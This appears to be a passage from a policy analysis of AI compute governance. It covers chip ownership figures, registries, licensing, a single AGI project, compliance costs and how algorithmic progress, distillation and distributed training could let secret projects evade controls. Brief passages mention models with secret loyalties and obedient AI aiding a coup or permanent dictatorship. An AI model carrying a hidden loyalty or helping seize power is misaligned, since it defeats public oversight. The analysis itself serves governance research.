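Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

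The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them for frontier AI. The table combines ownership estimates with usage figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed.

| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent company, end of 2025 | Used by the developer, end of 2025 (90% range) |
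|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) |
| Google DeepMind | About 5 million | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 2.3 million | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6 million) |
| SpaceXAI | Most of what it used | 0.6 million (0.6–0.7 million) |

These five developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But those two companies' compute was growing faster than the world total. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Epoch AI calculates that if they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

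### How the infrastructure could spread power

All these figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, media reports and published analysis. It leaves a significant minority of chips in an "Other" group, and some data centres it lists under one company belong partly to outside investors. Developers rarely say exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) often estimates this from their electricity capacity and spending. Legislators, journalists and competitors could see much more clearly whether one company was pulling far ahead if the law required companies to report this information to a public registry.

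A registry of chip owners would also need to include large rentals. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. This was a large shift in who could build frontier AI, but the owner of the chips stayed the same. Cloud companies could supply the rental data from their customer records.

Such records could also help reveal secret projects. If a company or ministry used far more compute than its announced models needed, outsiders would have reason to ask why. They would not learn whether a model had a secret loyalty, because training takes about the same compute whomever the model obeys. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. Auditors could at least use compute records to decide which projects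 to examine.

Competition authorities could use the records to judge whether a merger or an exclusive cloud contract would give one company too much compute. Governments could also reserve cheap capacity for universities, small companies or poorer countries. More ambitiously, a public reserve could buy most new chips and decide who gets them. This could spread compute much more evenly, but it would give the reserve's managers enormous influence over the industry.

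Carlsmith points out that governments unconvinced by the risk of misalignment might still accept mutual limits to prevent any one country from trying to gain military supremacy. Slower development could also give societies time to adapt their checks and balances to AI. However, he warns that democracies could lose their lead if authoritarian governments restrained their own developers less. Compute would then be spread more evenly between countries, but a dictatorship would be more likely to end up with the most powerful AI.

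### How it could gather power

At first, a compute threshold mainly burdens the largest developers, because newcomers' training runs fall below it. The effect can reverse when a newcomer grows large enough to need a licence, because by then its established rivals know the regulator well and may have helped write the rules. Barnett's suggestion of steering small buyers towards cloud services would also increase the biggest companies' share of chips, and some of these companies compete with their own customers. Google, for instance, rents compute to Anthropic and OpenAI while developing rival models, and customer checks could require it to ask how they plan to use the compute.

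An official who can stop a training run can also demand something in return for allowing it, such as a political donation or a change in how a model discusses the government. Outsiders might find such a bargain hard to detect, because a refusal made for political reasons could look just like one made for safety. A greater danger is that a government might restrict every developer except its own project, using a safety rule to create the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

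A slowdown would probably begin as an emergency measure, and governments often keep emergency powers for a long time. President Jimmy Carter declared a US national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

### The "draconian measures" argument

People who favour a slowdown often present it as a choice between a large risk of extinction and a delay that hardly matters in the long run. Some critics reply that a regime strong enough to control the world's compute could itself cause an irrevocable catastrophe. Their argument has five steps:

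1. AI chips are a general-purpose technology. Inspectors can make sure that uranium goes only to power stations without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity, but the same chips can do both dangerous and harmless work.
2. No known technique can identify only the dangerous work while protecting everyone else's privacy and freedom. Strict control therefore has to be intrusive.
3. Whoever runs the regime has great power, because it monitors so many people and controls such an important resource.
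4. At a time when democracies are weakening, someone could capture this power and use it to make their rule permanent.
5. Permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction if it caused vast suffering.

The contrast with uranium is weaker for frontier training, which takes so many chips that a high threshold affects only a few organisations. If better algorithms forced regulators to lower the threshold, the contrast would grow, because the controls would reach ordinary businesses and perhaps home computers. A worldwide halt lasting decades would require far more intrusion than customer checks at large clusters. Someone who accepts the whole argument can still support those checks and some export controls.

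The step about capture needs a comparison with a world that has no such regime. One company or government might gain exclusive access to superintelligence in that world too, so the comparison should measure how much the regime adds to the risk of permanent dictatorship.

The simple model from earlier suggests that even a small increase in the risk of permanent dictatorship could outweigh the infrastructure's benefit. With the model's illustrative numbers, the infrastructure prevents a catastrophe in 1.2% of all cases. If permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, the benefit disappears once the infrastructure raises the chance of dictatorship by 1.2 percentage points. That threshold would be 20 percentage points if the infrastructure were certain to work and leaders were certain to use it when needed.

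Most of the danger of abuse may lie in worlds where alignment is easy, because there a slowdown has no misalignment catastrophe to prevent and obedient AI makes a coup easier. In the example, 80% of worlds are easy, so an added risk of 1.5% in those worlds alone would cancel the benefit. This is a strong argument against a permanent worldwide regime that can shut down any data centre, but a weak one against keeping a record of who has the chips.

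### Permission and control

A regulator gains much less power if it controls no AI of its own. Carlsmith observes that the US aviation and drug regulators neither make the products they approve nor limit their industries to a single company. An AI regulator could likewise permit or forbid each step while developers kept their models and trade secrets and continued to compete. National governments already have the power to stop a technology, though some people may find even that power worrying.

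Rival states have no regulator they would all trust with their algorithms, so permission is hard to separate from control. They could manage without one by sharing their algorithms or developing advanced AI together, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the others. In a joint project, or if one country imposed the limits, whoever gives permission would also control the most powerful AI. Carlsmith is especially concerned about plans that rely on AI-powered military dominance by one country or coalition, even a democratic one.

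### A registry, a licensing agency and a single project

A public registry gives everyone information but doesn't give anyone the power to stop anything. It could help a would-be dictator find data centres worth seizing, but the biggest ones are hard to hide anyway, and the registry could publish each company's total compute without the addresses. It probably spreads power, but only modestly, because someone still has to act on the information.

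A licensing agency could do more both to spread power and to concentrate it. It could refuse to let a dominant developer train a much larger model until independent auditors had access to the current one, but it could also protect that developer from competitors. Its effect depends largely on whether it has authority over the government's own projects. If the president can dismiss its head at will, the agency is unlikely to restrain a project that the president wants.

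A single project is the riskiest of the three. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains how merging Western AGI development would concentrate power. No competing projects would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the rest of the world and would probably work more closely with the US government than separate projects would. Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might speed up in response. Forethought's best guess, held with a lot of uncertainty, is that centralisation would do more harm than good.

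Compute ownership could become far more concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each owner's percentage share and adding the results, so ten equal owners score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. On Epoch AI's figures, compute ownership scores roughly 1,200 to 1,500, depending on how Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split their combined share. If one project took over the compute of all five leading US companies, the score would rise above 5,000.

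Bringing in more governments would help. Forethought argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, it would be better for several democracies to run it, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. This is compatible with the worry about centralisation, because a project under several governments can be safer than one under a single government, while several competing projects are safer still.

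The claim that compute governance limits concentrations of power is therefore fairly convincing for a registry. For a licensing agency, it holds only under certain conditions, and for a single project, it depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

### Which safeguards would hold

To reduce the risk of abuse, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, adding sunset clauses (dates on which powers expire) and requiring transparency.

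Within a country, one body could keep the registry, another could judge safety, and the courts could hear appeals. Dividing authority makes abuse harder, but it also makes a timely slowdown less likely, because more people can block it. A compromise would let one agency order a halt of a few weeks and require the legislature's approval for anything longer.

An international project could divide authority among its members through votes. Forethought recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country might use advanced AI to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote the rest. With one vote per country, small states would have far more influence per person than large ones. But fixed shares could become very unrepresentative as populations changed.

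Sunset clauses work only if the people who hold a power can't renew it alone. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one over Iran. Congress had to vote to extend the surveillance powers in section 215 of the Patriot Act. It did so several times, but the powers lapsed in 2020 when it couldn't agree on another extension. An expiry date could also end a slowdown that was still necessary. Forethought wants any AGI project to begin under an interim agreement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

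Transparency makes other safeguards easier to enforce. A licensing agency that published its decisions and reasons would find it harder to favour a political ally. Publishing research would do more to spread power, because any company with enough money for compute could then compete with the leaders. But it would also help secret projects, which would make a slowdown harder to maintain.

Forethought suggests that a single project let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Rules could also stop the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But these would be policy choices, which leaders could reverse more easily than they could ignore real competitors. Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough, and asks what would stop a very powerful project from disregarding the checks on it.

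Member governments could keep some physical control by hosting the project's chips in several countries, each able to switch off its own share. Someone who captured the governing board would not then automatically control all the compute. This would offer much less protection once the project had a finished model, because a fraction of the chips might be enough to run it.

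## What the infrastructure costs if it is never needed

Society has to pay for the infrastructure even if nobody ever abuses it. The fourth premise of the insurance argument is that this premium is small. To test it, suppose that alignment turns out to be easy, nobody needs a slowdown, and the rules prevent little misuse. The premium then has six parts:

- Engineering, such as servers, firmware and new chip features.
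- Compliance, mainly staff time for reports, identity checks and audits.
- Lost sales, when the rules drive customers to other suppliers.
- Delayed benefits, when useful products reach people later.
- Barriers to entry, when fixed costs keep out small competitors.
- Political effort that officials and campaigners could have put into something else.

Published estimates mostly cover engineering and compliance. The premium excludes the cost of an actual slowdown.

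### What each instrument costs

The cheapest instrument is probably software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies. IAPS estimates that this would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It budgets $1,500–3,000 to set up each landmark server and $2,000–6,500 a year to run it, but calls these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, three dozen servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years.

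A later IAPS estimate is much higher. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, it assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers might reduce this, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service. Hiring 100 investigators at $200,000 each to follow up suspicious results would add $20 million a year.

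Reporting is also cheap by official estimates. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under Executive Order 14110. Every quarter, companies would have told the bureau about any training runs over 10²⁶ operations and any very large clusters they planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, with at most 15 companies over the thresholds. For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. If lawyers did all the work at $100 an hour, the total would be $500,000 a year.

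*How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* notes that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called the official estimate much too low. It also cites the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who expected each company to spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year, or about $9–12 million a year for 15 companies. Official estimates of this kind can be wrong in either direction. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

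The cost of customer checks depends mostly on how many companies have to make them. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. It estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure assumes 25 providers and the high one 1,837, because the high one includes every US telecommunications reseller, although the department thought the rule probably wouldn't apply to most of them. Between the two estimates, the number of companies rises 73-fold, while the average cost per company rises only about ninefold, from $11,000 to $93,000.

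The department estimated its own cost of reviewing 500 notifications at $409,200. But the total comes to just over $1 million using the inputs it lists, which are two officials spending ten hours each per notification at $102.30 an hour.

The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal was too sweeping. The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme, because one of its main aims was to stop foreign hackers from renting servers. Checks that applied only to customers with enough chips for a frontier training run would involve far fewer companies and would probably cost much closer to the low estimate.

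For the EU's duties on developers, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares the cost of compliance with the total investment in a model, including chips, other equipment, staff and energy:

| Training compute | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
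| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were discussing, and it based these figures on a demanding draft from the European Parliament, not the final law. It also charged the full price of the chips to a single model, which understates the percentages because developers reuse chips. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, for AI systems and models in general. That percentage can't sensibly apply to the largest models, since 17% of €2 billion would be €340 million for work that a small team could do in a few months.

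Most of this money would pay for safety tests and documentation. The compute threshold only determines which developers have to do this work, so counting the whole amount as a cost of compute governance would overstate the insurance premium.

Metering built into chips is harder to price. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has 10,000 security blocks that count down a usage allowance. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on an H100, or 0.5%. The claim that metering would take up less than 1% of a chip's area is based on this estimate.

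Chip area is a poor measure of the full cost, because chip companies would also have to pay for the years of development described earlier. Another design puts a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world, but nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. The cheapest approach would adapt counters that the H100 already has for operations, data transfers and power use, but Ansari considers it the easiest for a determined owner to defeat.

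### Compared with spending on AI

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the company's net income as $65.3 billion, or about $30 million an hour.

| Instrument | High estimate of yearly cost | Time Nvidia takes to earn it |
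|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | $12 million | 25 minutes |
| Location checks | $12.5 million | 25 minutes |
| Broad cloud customer checks | $171.7 million | 6 hours |
| On-chip metering, manufacturing only | $0.6 billion | 20 hours |

The figure for metering is based on a 0.5% increase in all of Nvidia's production costs. That is probably too high, because those costs also include memory, networking and assembly. But a loss of performance could be much more expensive. At the third-quarter rate, customers buy about $430 billion of data-centre hardware from Nvidia a year, so if metering slowed the chips by 1%, customers would lose computing power worth about $4.3 billion.

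A real slowdown would cost far more than the infrastructure. If customers halved their purchases from Nvidia for a year, its data-centre revenue would fall by about $215 billion. Society would lose less money than that, because customers would spend some of it on other things, but it would also lose the benefits of the delayed AI.

If having the infrastructure added a 1% chance each year of an unnecessary slowdown on this scale, the expected loss would be about $2 billion a year, or ten times the combined cost of reporting, location checks and broad customer checks. This loss isn't part of the premium, but it means that a system that is cheap to run could still be expensive overall if it makes false alarms more likely.

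### Delays, small companies and political effort

Delaying a release can cost a developer more than the paperwork does. The Future Society allows 5.3 months for the internal evaluation of a 10²⁶ FLOP model. If the developer had to hold the model back that long, and its capital cost 10% a year, the delay would cost about €89 million, more than 60 times as much as compliance itself. The developer could avoid most of this cost by testing the model during development. The proposed US reporting rule would have caused little such delay, because it required companies only to notify the bureau, not to get its permission to start training.

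Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small companies. By The Future Society's figures, a 10²⁶ FLOP model requires 33 times as much investment as a 10²⁴ FLOP model, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. A high threshold largely avoids this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security described every company over its reporting thresholds as a well-resourced technology company. By contrast, about 99% of the telecommunications resellers in the Commerce Department's high estimate have fewer than 500 employees, and $93,000 a year would be a serious expense for many of them.

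Political effort is the hardest part to estimate. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill, in May 2025, and industry groups were soon lobbying against it. If safety campaigners can persuade Congress to pass only one major AI law in several years, choosing a compute law means giving up whatever else they could have won, perhaps stronger liability rules or more money for defences against pandemics. For someone confident that alignment is easy, this lost opportunity may be the largest part of the insurance premium.

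### Lost chip sales

Among compute governance measures, export restrictions have caused the largest losses disclosed by a chip company. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. For the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. It also said that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s.

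Whether the controls will permanently reduce US companies' market share is disputed. Nvidia worries that tracking would make foreign customers distrust its chips, and Transformer reports the related argument that governments might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. But Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year in 2025, while one estimate put China's annual demand for H20s at 1.8 million. Demand elsewhere has also more than made up for the lost sales so far. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing, shows that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter without any data-centre computing sales to China. US companies could still lose market share in the long term, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have more reason to develop their own chips.

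One way to decide whether a lost sale belongs in the premium is to ask whether it would still be lost if the government kept the monitoring but dropped the export restriction. Nvidia would not have lost the H20 sales in that case, because it lost them to a licence requirement aimed at China. It would have lost them even if no chip reported its location, so they are a cost of trade and security policy.

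The premium should include sales that Nvidia loses because buyers object to tracking. If these came to 1% of its data-centre revenue, Nvidia would lose about $4.3 billion a year in sales and, at its current margin, about $3.2 billion in gross profit. The loss to society would be smaller, because some buyers would choose another supplier that suited them almost as well.

Tracking could also increase sales. IAPS suggests that governments with a reliable way to detect smuggling would have less need for export bans on whole countries. Sellers might then reach customers they can't supply today, so it isn't clear that location checks would reduce sales.

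### Does the premium grow?

Critics can accept all these figures and still object that they describe only the first year. Agencies expand and thresholds shift to cover more companies, so a duty that begins with 15 companies may later apply to thousands. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the US reporting rule's use of compute thresholds when the rule was first proposed.

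A fixed threshold will cover more developers as training runs grow, even if officials change nothing. At the growth rate given earlier, a developer whose largest run in 2024 was a thousandth of the US threshold will reach it about five years later. Officials can also add to the burden. The US proposal listed topics the bureau would ask about, such as safety tests and security measures, but said that the questions "may not be limited to" them. The bureau also planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one.

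Banking shows how expensive a mature system of customer checks can become. The 19 institutions in the survey described earlier spent 14 times the highest official estimate of what the whole cloud rule would cost. Cloud companies would avoid costs like these only while the threshold stayed high.

Supporters reply that reporting duties can be narrow and can expire. Under the US proposal, a company could stop filing once it had told the bureau for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report. The bureau also expected to update its thresholds, which might limit how many companies had to report as the industry grew. Sastry and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing which computing technologies the rules cover. Ansari notes that the EU can update its threshold, but that the law has no formula for doing so automatically. According to Ansari, some researchers want to raise the threshold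 to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Policymakers can also scale back AI rules. Amendments to SB 53, California's bill on frontier models, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed several duties, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposes simpler digital rules that should save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though only part of that package concerns AI.

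The reply is convincing for a carefully written reporting rule, but the US proposal would have met only half of the standard. It would have released individual companies after seven quarters without activity, but the rule itself had no expiry date. A safer design would raise the threshold each year in line with the largest training runs, unless officials published evidence that smaller models had become dangerous. It would also end the reporting duty after a few years unless legislators renewed it. This would keep the burden small, but the duty might expire shortly before governments needed it.

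### Which instruments are worth buying for hard worlds alone

A sceptic may believe that the infrastructure brings no benefit if alignment is easy. Each instrument must then justify its cost by slightly increasing the chance of preventing a catastrophe if alignment is hard. Suppose a catastrophe costs one year of world output, roughly $100 trillion. This figure favours the sceptic because it is far too low for an event that might kill everyone.

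Location checks would cost $12.5 million a year, or $125 million over ten years, and would break even if they reduced the chance of catastrophe during that time by one in 800,000. Reporting has about the same break-even point. Broad customer checks would have to reduce the chance by about one in 58,000, and on-chip metering, assuming a 1% loss of performance, by about one in 2,000. On the same scale, the earlier model's premium of 0.6 would be $600 billion, which is far too high an estimate of direct costs.

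These break-even points are so low that almost any measure could meet them, including many that have nothing to do with compute. A measure should therefore also let a government do something in a crisis that it otherwise couldn't. Reporting at a high threshold passes this test because it shows officials which companies a limit would affect. Customer checks at the largest clusters also pass because they come with the power to cut off access. Location checks and a chip registry are useful mainly together. If recording each chip cost $5, a registry of all 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count would still cost only about $100 million.

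The same reasoning counts against identity checks on every cloud customer. Small resellers account for most of the high estimate, but few of them could host a frontier training run. Checking their customers would therefore add almost nothing to a government's ability to slow AI development. Rules that make developers wait for permission in normal times need a stronger justification than the possibility that alignment is hard alone, because the delays could cost far more than the paperwork.

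On-chip metering would be valuable for a long international slowdown, but no one yet knows how much it would reduce performance. Governments can pay for prototypes now and measure the loss before they decide whether to require metering in every chip. That research is worth funding even for someone who thinks alignment is unlikely to be hard, because new hardware takes a long time to spread.

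## Will control of compute still give control of AI?

The fifth premise of the insurance argument is that the infrastructure will still exist and work when governments need it. It will keep working only as long as dangerous AI requires more chips than anyone could gather unnoticed. The main threat to this condition is better algorithms, which let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

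### How fast a secret project could catch up

Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Carlsmith applies this to a pause. Suppose the leading developer stops while a secret project continues with the same algorithms but fewer chips. Each halving is worth as much to the project as doubling its chips, so the time it needs to match the leader is

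halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ project's compute)

A project with 10% of the leader's compute can catch up once the compute required has halved 3.3 times, which takes a little over two years. A project with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. If the leader had stopped at a safe level, the danger would come when the project went past that level rather than when it caught up.

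Later research suggests that small projects gain less from new algorithms than these figures imply. Ho and colleagues had found that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed inventions from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. The inventions they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and published estimates for others added less than another tenfold. If the total gain was less than 100-fold over these eleven years, the compute needed for a given level of performance took at least 20 months to halve.

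Much of the rest came from inventions that help more as training runs grow. The most important was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In the experiments it was 8 times as efficient as an older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves only 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A secret project would miss part of any such gain. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and even 1% of a leading developer's compute could train far larger ones. 20 months is therefore probably too slow for a well-funded project.

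*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. For runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, halving every 13 months. A secret project could copy any dataset that was public when the pause began, but it would have to make later improvements itself.

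| Basis of the estimate | Halving time | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Patel and Han, small models | 13 months | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | At least 20 months | At least 5.5 years | At least 11 years |

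### Has progress become faster?

None of these estimates covers 2026, when progress at the leading companies seems to have accelerated. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

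If algorithmic efficiency had accelerated by the same factor, the halving time would be about five weeks, and a project with 1% of the leader's compute could catch up in seven or eight months. That estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because a developer can also reduce loss by using more compute, so a faster fall in loss doesn't show how much the algorithms have improved.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and much more compute at once, so part of the acceleration is a one-off. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's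 concern that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that there was little test data and that the newer models divide text into different fragments.

If gw is right, the data are good news for compute governance, since they show how much the frontier still depends on large training runs. The worse possibility is that AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI making overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that Anthropic has already crossed it. Overall progress differs from algorithmic efficiency, but if efficiency also improved at twice the pace Ho and colleagues found, the halving time would be 4 months. A project with 10% of the leader's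 compute would then catch up in 13 months, and one with 1% in 27.

### What a pause would do to the pace

A secret project could not count on progress continuing at the old pace. Carlsmith expects that a pause would slow progress if fewer people worked on AI capabilities and they had less compute for experiments. According to Gundlach and colleagues, some apparent progress in algorithms may come from using existing ones at ever larger scale. If a pause stopped training runs from growing, these gains would stop too. If the halving time were 16 months, twice the central estimate, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would have to wait 4.4 years, and one with 1% almost nine.

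Automated research could cancel this effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI quickly takes over more research tasks and the amount of research each chip supports also grows quickly. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, estimates of which differ by a factor of about ten.

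This would be a serious problem for an agreement that capped the number of chips but allowed research to continue. It is less worrying for a small secret project, which could not run nearly as many AI researchers as a leading company. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold a small project back even if it had plenty of ideas. However, if legitimate developers kept improving their algorithms during a slowdown and those algorithms leaked to a secret project, the project would benefit without doing the research.

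### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs usually take place in one data centre because the chips have to exchange information constantly. New methods reduce this need by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine what their copies have learned. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that the sites training one of them, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ansari also cites research that found large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

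Kimi K3, the open-weight model discussed earlier, has 280 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. Spreading a run over several sites doesn't reduce the total number of chips it needs, and the slower connections between sites usually waste some of the chips' capacity. But it makes each site smaller and harder to identify by satellite, and it can prevent any single cloud company from seeing the whole run.

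Mueller, a scholar whose argument Ansari summarises, says AI compute is just distributed computing, so to govern it as a general capability a government would have to control all distributed computing. Ansari thinks frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods continue to scale. A registry of AI chips would be less affected than satellite surveillance, because it records each chip wherever its owner puts it. But it would not help against training on gaming chips, which most proposals leave out.

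### More compute for running models

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it think for longer. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more compute each time someone runs them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. According to Mowshowitz, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from longer thinking and from better training after pretraining. An authority that judged OpenAI's models by their pretraining alone would have missed most of that progress.

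This shift weakens limits on training runs much more than it weakens control of chips. The 32,000 H100s that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days could instead run 800 copies of Kimi K3, at 40 chips per copy, with each copy serving many agents. No training threshold would apply to that use. Someone with 320 chips could run only eight copies. A limit on a facility's total capacity, like the reporting rule for clusters in Executive Order 14110, would cover both uses.

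It also complicates Plan A's initial stop on new training. If the models that data centres could still run were able to do useful AI research given enough time, capabilities might advance during the pause. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones, which would be much more intrusive.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer reach a given capability with much less compute, because the compute-intensive learning already happened when the stronger model was trained. The technique is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

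On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped the companies. Reuters reported in November that one US official said the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

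Distillation can shorten the catch-up time considerably. If it reduced the compute a project needed by a factor of four, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would have the equivalent of 40%. With compute requirements halving every 8 months, it would catch up in about 11 months instead of 27. But distillation mostly copies what stronger models can already do. In a worldwide pause, a secret project that reached the frontier would have no stronger model to learn from and would have to continue by slower means.

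Controls on chips do little to prevent distillation, since the developer of the stronger model supplies most of the compute. Limits on who can use the stronger model, and how much, are more relevant. Distillation also creates a gap in a country's own compute thresholds. Ansari describes a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and distils it into a smaller product that falls below the threshold. A rule could close this gap by applying to the large model even if the company kept it private, or by counting the large model's compute towards the product's total.

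### Chips from outside the controlled supply chain

Compute governance would also fail if a country that rejected it could make enough advanced chips of its own. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

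If each site represented a single project, the one with 7% of the compute would need 3.8 halvings to catch up, which would take about 2.6 years at 8 months per halving or 4.2 years at 13 months. But comparing single sites makes China look weaker than it is. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned roughly half as much compute as OpenAI used. If the Chinese government put most of it into one project, that project would be about one halving behind OpenAI. This fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take about a year to catch up after a US halt, though that estimate depends on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones.

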